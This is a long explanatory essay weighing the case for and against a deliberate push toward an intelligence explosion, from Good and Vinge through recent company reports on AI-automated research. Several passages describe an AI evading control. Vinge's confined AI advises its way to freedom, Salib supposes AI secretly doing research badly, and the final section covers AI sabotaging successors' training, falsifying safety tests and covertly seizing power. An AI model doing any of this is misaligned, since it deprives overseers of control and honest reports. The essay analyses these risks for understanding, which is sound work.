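# Is deliberately triggering a technological Singularity a catastrophic risk? The arguments for and against trying

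## What a deliberate push for the Singularity is, and where the dispute began

The Technological Singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines far more intelligent than humans drive change that people can no longer predict or steer. Some people have set out to bring it about because they think a world without it is dangerous too. Others think the attempt would be the most dangerous thing anyone has ever done. The argument goes back at least to the 1960s, and two of its best-known figures have been on both sides.

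The mechanism most of them have in mind is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If this feedback is strong enough, AI ability grows very fast, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. The three are often discussed together, but they don't have to occur together. A company could use AI to improve AI for years without an explosion if each round brought a smaller improvement than the last, and superintelligence could also arrive slowly, through decades of ordinary research.

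The feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which everyone is alive and comfortable could still qualify if people had permanently lost any say in what happens next. Much of the worry concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An aligned system could still do harm if its developers intended it, but without alignment their intentions would have little effect on what the system does.

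Confusing two kinds of hazard leads to miscalculating the danger. A state hazard grows with the time spent in a given condition. For example, sleeping in a house with a faulty gas boiler is roughly twice as dangerous over two winters as over one. Living with nuclear weapons is a state hazard for humanity. A step hazard comes with each advance, however fast or slow, as when someone crosses a busy road on foot. Waiting on the kerb for an hour first doesn't make the crossing safer unless the pedestrian uses the time to find a better place to cross. Switching on an AI system more capable than any before it is a step hazard for humanity.

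Suppose, for illustration, that the world carries a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Over fifty years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent (1 − 0.998^50). Five steps toward superintelligence at 2 percent each carry almost the same total risk, 9.6 percent, but that risk does not accumulate with time. Moving faster therefore reduces the yearly risk that builds up along the way, but leaves the risk of the steps unchanged, or raises it if careful preparation is what makes a step safe. Much of the case for a push rests on the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of death or disaster that exists without superintelligence, while much of the case against rests on the risk of the steps.

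### When a push is deliberate

A push for the Singularity is deliberate when someone plans to start or speed up recursive self-improvement. For example, a company might staff a programme to automate its own research, set milestones and reserve computing power for it. Leading AI companies now run efforts of this kind. The extreme case is a single project whose whole purpose is to set off an intelligence explosion. A company is drifting rather than pushing if its research speeds up without anyone planning it, because its engineers started using AI coding assistants to save time.

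A Singularity could also happen without a deliberate push. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He also thought that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" without anyone intending it. A deliberate push differs in that a person or a board could decide against it, so it makes sense to ask whether they should.

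### Good's first sentence, and his second thoughts

Irving John Good was a statistician who had worked under Alan Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In 1951, Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Good was more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

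The paper is famous for a short argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything again. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He also thought that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, spending twice as much would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

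Good added that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that people who quote the passage tend to leave off this ending, though Vinge quoted it whole. The condition is strange because it makes people depend on the machine's own advice about how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already trustworthy when they ask.

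Good does not explain in the paper's opening why survival should depend on building an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat's explanation, which is partly a biographer's inference, is that Good had watched early computers help defeat Germany and by the 1960s faced a nuclear arms race that seemed to call for better thinking than people could manage. In a 1962 essay, Good predicted overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because robots would do the work, but he expected the machines to help solve both. A few years after the famous paper, Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, stressed the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine along with its promise, and proposed that someone start an association to deal with those dangers. He did not put a number on either of the risks that he weighed against each other in the famous paper's first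 sentence.

Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's long-time assistant. In it Good describes the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as a product of the Cold War and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'" because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He also wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

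The evidence for this reversal is decent but thin, because it rests on one document that the public knows through one author, Barrat. The IEEE Computer Society's profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, confirms the award but doesn't mention a change of heart. Barrat is also a little loose with details, giving Good's birth year as 1915 where the society gives December 1916. But he quotes the passage directly, and it is too odd and too much in Good's manner to look like a botched paraphrase. Good hedged by writing "suspects". His substitution makes human extinction depend on the early construction of the machine, which taken literally implies that humanity would be safe without it. He may not have meant that, but he plainly came to believe that rivalry would get the machine built whether or not it was wise.

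### Vinge asks whether anyone could stop it

Vinge had taken that view of rivalry five years earlier, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In one section of his essay, he asks whether the Singularity can be avoided and gives two answers.

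The Singularity might be impossible. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. If they were right, the hardware of the day fell short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. Vinge wrote that in this case, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then settle into a golden age, but progress would end.

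But if the Singularity can happen, Vinge wrote, it will. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic edge, so a law against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He was no more hopeful about confining the machine. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoners would get a year of thinking for every half-minute or so of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that within a few such years they would come up with helpful advice that happened to free them. He thought building strict rules into the machine's mind would also fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted model, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

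Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results and thought it might not be the most frightening of them. He advised using what freedom remained at the start, when small actions could have large effects, and suggested more work on extending human intelligence through networks and better interfaces. His essay is still the classic statement of the view that refusing to build the technology changes only who builds it. It is weaker as evidence than its fame suggests, because he gives a reason why people would get around bans but does not examine any actual ban. A ban that delays a technology by twenty years also has an effect, even if it fails in the end.

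### Yudkowsky's plan, and why he dropped it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) describes a deliberate push in its purest form. He called the document an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than forecasting it. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, version 1.0 went out to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty.

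The plan was for volunteers to write an open-source AI architecture, which would first be used to help programmers find bugs. Cheaper software would attract money to create an industry, which would bring in more programmers and far more computing power. This would lead to a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, each time using the ability it had gained. A nonprofit institute would pay for the last stage, on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky wanted this finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

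His plan included a political strategy. He hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians, and he wrote that the movement should be prepared to oppose regulation of AI or, failing that, evade it. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had earlier planned to run the final program across the internet, but dropped the idea largely because it would have been an easy target for regulators and protesters.

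Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. He counted any event that sterilised the Earth as a failure, and wars that killed billions as at least a partial failure, but he attributed all of that danger to not building AI in time. In the terms above, he assumed a large background hazard and a step hazard of about zero, and under those assumptions a push is always the better choice. The nanotechnological warfare on which he based his deadline has not happened.

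In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI." According to Timelines, the mission on its tax forms was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Within a year Yudkowsky had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical work that considers whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world and sets out design features meant to make it benevolent. He therefore recognised almost from the beginning that the machine might need to be made benevolent, but he treated this as a precaution because he assumed that a mind much more intelligent than ours would also be morally better.

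In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the collapse of that assumption to 2002 and traces it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot used a physical effect that forces a particular outcome, along with whatever earlier events lead to it. The effect has no mind, yet things turn out as though somebody had arranged them. Natural selection also produces intricate results without a mind. Comparing both with human intelligence, he saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow part of what was possible.

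On this view, an intelligent machine needs a model that connects possible actions with their outcomes, and a utility function, which is a rule that scores those outcomes. The same model with a different utility function would lead the machine to pursue different outcomes, and however good the model is, the utility function need not be humane. Yudkowsky then re-examined a goal system he had designed in 1997 and saw a problem he had missed for six years. If the system was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything within reach, including the human species, into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

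The argument shows that high intelligence can serve any goal, which refutes the claim that a push is safe because superintelligence will be good by nature. It doesn't show how often developers who know about the problem would fail to solve it. The 1997 design is a telling case because its author meant well and tried hard, but it was only a sketch and nobody ever ran it.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why the realisation led him to stop rather than fix the design and press on. His careful arguments for going ahead at full speed had even allowed for a fundamental mistake, but the mistake would have killed everyone anyway. Being the most responsible project in the field would not have helped, because he was "not being graded on a curve." He concluded that nobody should proceed until they know positively that the ground is safe. He gave up the haste, but for years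 he still regarded self-improving AI as the best hope for humanity's future. The institute's present call to halt AI development came much later.

A commenter under the essay quickly identified a gap in the rule. He objected that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so whoever insisted on safety first was unlikely to finish first. Another reader, addressing him as Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. Yudkowsky's own answer was mostly psychological. He said that AI researchers find it easy to picture a rival's headlines and hard to picture the deaths their own error would cause. That may well be true, but it leaves open what to do if the rival is real and more reckless.

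In 2000, others were asking whether to build such things at all. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, so knowledge alone might one day be enough for mass destruction, without rare materials or a state's resources. He expected defensive shields to come too late or to be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. He therefore saw relinquishment as the only realistic course, by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that the developments were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The young Yudkowsky feared the same technology as Joy that year, but wanted to hurry rather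 than stop.

### Three alternatives to a push

Some of this disagreement is about how dangerous a push would be. A surprising amount of it is about what would happen otherwise. If a given project does not try to start an intelligence explosion, then perhaps nobody ever builds superintelligence, or somebody builds it later, or a rival builds it first. The risk that the push adds is a difference:

added risk = risk of existential catastrophe with the push − risk of existential catastrophe under the alternative

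This example again uses invented numbers and looks ahead one century. It assumes a background hazard of existential catastrophe of 0.1 percent a year. The push has a step hazard of 20 percent and, if it goes well, removes the background hazard altogether, which is a generous assumption. Twenty years of preparation would halve the step hazard to 10 percent. The rival is hastier than the project making the decision, and has a step hazard of 30 percent.

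| If this project holds back | Risk over the century without the push | Risk the push adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligence | 9.5% | +10.5 points |
| Somebody builds it twenty years later, with better preparation | 11.8% | +8.2 points |
| A hastier rival builds it now | 30% | −10 points |

Each row compares the same push with a different alternative. The push looks reckless compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence or one that waits, but it looks like a rescue compared with a world in which a rival builds it. Joy was arguing for a world in which nobody builds it. Good in 1965 and Yudkowsky in 2000 compared the push with a world that has no superintelligence in time, but they thought the background danger in that world was enormous. After 2002, Yudkowsky compared it with a later, better-prepared attempt. Vinge, and Good in his old age, thought the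 only alternative was a rival building it.

A project that holds back cannot choose which row applies and can only estimate the odds. Suppose it expects that either the world will wait the twenty years or the hastier rival will push first, and it gives the second outcome a probability q. The risk of holding back is then 30q + 11.8(1 − q) percent, which equals the push's 20 percent when q is about 0.45. Pushing lowers the total risk if q is higher than that and raises it if q is lower. This also depends on the rival being more dangerous than the project. If the rival's step hazard were also 20 percent, pushing would not lower the risk at any value of q.

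## Whether AI improving AI would run away

The figures in that comparison apply only if a push would produce superintelligence. It might not, because the feedback could weaken with each round instead of strengthening. Whether it weakens depends largely on how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find.

### The loop, step by step

An AI system's ability comes from computing power and software, which here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms and training methods. Researchers improve the software by thinking of a change, coding it, testing it on a small model and, if it works, using it in the next large one. A good change lets developers reach the same ability with less computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls by roughly a factor of three each year, so software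 efficiency doubles every seven or eight months.

This saving makes the next model cheaper or better whoever does the research, but when AI does it, the saving also adds researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the system. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies. The added researchers find further improvements, which make room for still more copies, and in principle all this could happen without any new chips.

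Two things work against the loop. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, and they tend to find the easy improvements first. The economist Charles Jones built both effects into a model of technological progress in 1995, and people who study intelligence explosions have adapted it:

growth rate of software = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, measured by how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. E is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is lower, the speed less than doubles. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out.

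Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort is then proportional to the level of software, so S can replace E:

growth rate of software ∝ S^(λ − β)

The ratio λ/β is usually called r. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, r is the number of times software eventually doubles for each doubling of effort. At r = 2, doubling the research staff leads to two doublings of software, which quadruples the staff.

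This example assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes six months, a little faster than the recent pace. At r = 2, β is 0.5, and each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. If no limit intervened, software would be infinitely good by then. At r = 0.5, β is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software improves by the same absolute amount each month.

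| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 3 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 511 years |

The threshold at r = 1 matters less for planning the next decade than it does in the mathematics. The curve reaches infinity only when r is above 1, but a loop at 0.8, though it slows over time, takes only about four times as long as a loop at 1.2 to make software a thousand times better.

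### What r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing the effort that went into a type of software with how much the software improved. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho got a value below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image-recognition software, with wide uncertainty. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They also estimated how far software is from its ultimate limits and how much progress would speed up when research was first fully automated. They gave about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

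The estimates range from well below the threshold to well above it, so they cannot settle whether the loop would run away. They also rely on historical data from a period when computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress attributed to researchers' thinking may have come from larger experiments. If so, a surge of AI researchers without new chips would achieve less than the estimates imply.

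The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each round of improvement takes time, because a person or an AI has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls this time the generation time. In the r = 2 case above, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours. If training a new model takes even a week, software can keep to that schedule only by doubling many times in a single generation.

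Ord proves that growth with discrete steps reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. How much each generation improves hardly matters, provided the total has no ceiling. An old example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, meets this condition. If computers do the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But some parts of a real generation are hard to speed up. Ord points out that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, while improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the helper software around a model in seconds, but the gains from that alone soon become small.

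Ord therefore expects something less tidy than a runaway curve. Growth would start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens the generations. When the generations cannot get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and then level off as the systems approached some limit. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with those above, although the threshold is 1 in both cases.)

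Ord's result removes the infinity, which he doubts anyone in the field believed in, but progress could still be very fast. If AI only made research ten times faster, with no explosion, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period unless they assume the shape of the whole curve, because weak returns now could give way to strong ones later, or the other way round. A value of r measured this year is therefore weaker evidence about the twentieth round of the loop than about the next few.

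### Scarce chips and stubborn tasks

Critics of the runaway story mostly argue that research needs other inputs besides researchers, such as the chips AI companies use to train models and test ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and most of them may end up waiting to run theirs.

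How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI's work on improving AI depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power were substitutes, so abundant AI labour could make up for much of a shortage of chips. When they accounted for frontier experiments growing along with AI models, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back research however many researchers there were. Four companies over ten years do not provide enough data to tell which result is right.

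Defenders of the loop reply that better software also lets companies run more experiments on the same chips. If a new training method halves the computing power a model needs, a company can run twice as many tests. This is a good reply for small experiments, but it is weaker if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale, because companies tend to use the freed computing power to train a larger model rather than to train the old one more often.

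Tasks that AI cannot do would similarly limit how much it speeds up research. Computer engineers know this principle as Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up of a program when only part of it runs faster. If AI does 90 percent of research ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, the whole would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that reviewing code had become a new bottleneck at the company, because its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went into its products and systems, and engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

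Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has examined what it implies about research as a whole. Suppose that programming used to take half of a researcher's time and that each useful piece of code still needs a fixed amount of other work. Then even instant programming could only double the output of useful code. An eightfold rise means either that useful code needs less other work than this assumes or that much of the extra code is worth little. Both are probably true to some extent, since people write things they would once have skipped when coding takes almost no effort.

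The most important human contribution may be judging which experiments to run. Anthropic reports that Claude is extremely good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

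Claude also did well on the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that was closed. Two people closed 23 percent in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

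To test judgement more directly, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's answer to be better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' answers were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude was apparently better at spotting a bad turn than at improving on a strong choice, though the judge's biases may have affected the results.

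Anthropic answers that most progress doesn't depend on brilliant choices. Ideas as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale things up, see what breaks and fix it. This seems to describe the last decade accurately. It implies that AI without much judgement could still speed up research a lot, but it doesn't show that such AI could keep making progress once the existing ideas ran out.

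### Whether an AI would want a better successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, also doubts the loop. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reasons as people to avoid building a more capable AI, since its successor might pursue other goals and push it aside. People who worry about AI usually assume that such a system would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

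Copying the goals into the successor would not necessarily help. Suppose an AI's goal is to produce as many paper clips as possible itself, and it gives its successor the same goal. The successor would count only the paper clips that it produces, so the two would compete for steel, and the original would be the weaker one. Salib also argues that an AI that modifies its own code would still face many of the difficulties that people face in alignment.

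The outcome then depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving AI, recognising the danger of misaligned AI, and solving alignment. A system that can improve AI before it can recognise the danger would go ahead, while one that recognises the danger but cannot yet solve alignment would hold back. Salib thinks the second case is more likely, because roughly human intelligence is enough to see the danger but has not been enough to solve alignment. He adds that AI systems may find it easier than people do to agree not to race. He predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way," progress will level off for a time at about human ability.

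Salib's argument depends mostly on that condition. In a deliberate push, people decide to train the successor and assign the AI its research. For the loop to stop, the system would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly, and its developers would have to fail to train that behaviour away. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Progress there has not levelled off. That doesn't refute Salib, because today's systems may not have the stable long-term goals that his argument requires. His argument makes it less likely that an AI would start the loop on its own, but it is much weaker when a company runs the loop on purpose.

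### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its own research AI does. The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. It worked with people on more than 90 percent, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes that the company acknowledges two weaknesses, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

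If the 26 percent of tasks took no time and the rest went at the old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The best outside estimate of the actual speed-up comes from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff and published their findings on 5 November. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the nonprofit Epoch AI builds from many benchmark tests. Since October 2025, the company's scores on that version have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

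Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but regards that figure as very uncertain. METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the models' abilities, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He also said that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

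Much of the acceleration is invisible to outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models rule this out, and including them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model.

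Employees gave far higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them little thought and partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey. It also warned that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it, which seems to have happened.

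None of this gives a value of r. AI assistance would make research faster at first even if r were well below 1, just as hiring more people would. A runaway loop would produce a speed-up that kept growing after AI had taken over nearly all the work, and no company has reached that point. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

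OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar mixture of fast improvement and remaining gaps. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents can finish alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents managed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Tasks like the latter may be the slow remainder that limits the overall speedup under Amdahl's law.

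Google DeepMind gave the most sceptical account. In October it reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, although AI wrote more than 75 percent of its working code (iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ*, 2026, a Russian news report). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to work on them. The laboratory's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so the figures are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none. DeepMind attributed the especially strong result of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more investment and computing power.

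Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's faster progress, in an interview that Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) summarises. He may have been thinking of models released after the October report, but he gave no measurements, and he was explaining to a newspaper why Google had caught up with its rivals. The October figures are the better evidence until DeepMind publishes new ones.

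### When research might become fully automatic

By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. In its own report, OpenAI asks readers not to take its measurements as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The two statements are compatible if people keep choosing the direction of the research, but such an AI researcher would provide most of what recursive self-improvement requires.

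Mowshowitz says METR's report led many people outside the companies to bring their forecasts forward. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He says a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong, research could hit a bottleneck, or the companies could stop. Forecasts that people revised because of METR's report are not independent evidence for it.

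Some specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give similar dates. In interviews published in October, they told the consultancy Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to twelve months. They know things that outsiders don't, but many people at their companies joined because they expected this to happen.

In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies and universities at length. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at AI research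 for internal use. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. But evidence of partial automation has not resolved whether progress would explode after automation, which was the point of disagreement.

### If the loop fizzles

The arguments for and against deliberately triggering a Singularity both depend on a strong feedback loop, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. A fast loop would leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes between one system and the next, but it might also bring superintelligence soon enough to prevent deaths and disasters that would otherwise happen in the meantime. If the loop is weak, trying to trigger a Singularity would bring less of both the danger and the benefit.

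In the earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, the push added 10.5 points of risk compared with a century in which nobody ever built superintelligence. If the loop has only a 30 percent chance of running away, and the push changes nothing when it doesn't, the added risk falls to 0.3 × 10.5, or about 3 points. If the alternative is the hastier rival, and the rival's loop would run away in exactly the same circumstances, the benefit of pushing first falls from 10 points to 3. In both cases, doubt about the loop makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better.

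An attempt that failed to start a runaway loop would still change something. Companies could also reach superintelligence slowly by adding chips, and Anthropic expects major changes even if AI stopped improving today, because its models already find serious software flaws faster than people can fix them. Ord describes a middle case in which progress becomes ten times faster and stays at that speed, leaving people about five weeks to respond to what used to be a year of progress.

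## How a push could end in catastrophe

A successful push would bring AI systems far more capable than today's into use within a few years, or perhaps months. Toby Ord opens *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with four reasons why having AI improve AI might be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research and public deliberation. A single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, because the jumps between models would be larger. And a company a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with far more capable systems than theirs, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

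### How a flaw could pass from one system to the next

An AI system that does AI research may write its successor's training data, grade the successor's answers and program the experiments that test whether the successor is safe. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a misaligned system could plant its own goals in the training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour in the model it was grading. People would then trust the successor on false evidence and hand it more of the research.

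Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes one path to catastrophe in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A group of AI agents sets up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers. The group recruits newer and more capable models and weakens the security systems that might expose it. As the company delegates more work, the group gains control of the development of all its future AI. If governments and armed forces depend on the company's systems by then, the group can seize power by force. Cotra calls this scenario plausible rather than certain, and every stage requires people to keep delegating without noticing anything wrong.

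A successor could also drift from its developers' intentions without any sabotage, because training copies goals imperfectly. Suppose each handover from one system to the next has a 99 percent chance of preserving the intended goals. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that fifty handovers all succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. That leaves about a 40 percent chance that the last system pursues unintended goals.

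Repair would change the result a great deal. Suppose that whenever a system is misaligned, its developers have a 50 percent chance of noticing and restoring the intended goals in the next one. The chance that the latest system is misaligned levels off at about 2 percent (0.01 / 0.51). But there is still a 40 percent chance that at least one of the fifty handovers goes wrong. Repair is therefore enough only if a misaligned system can't do irreversible damage, or disable the repair process, in the round or two before anyone catches it.

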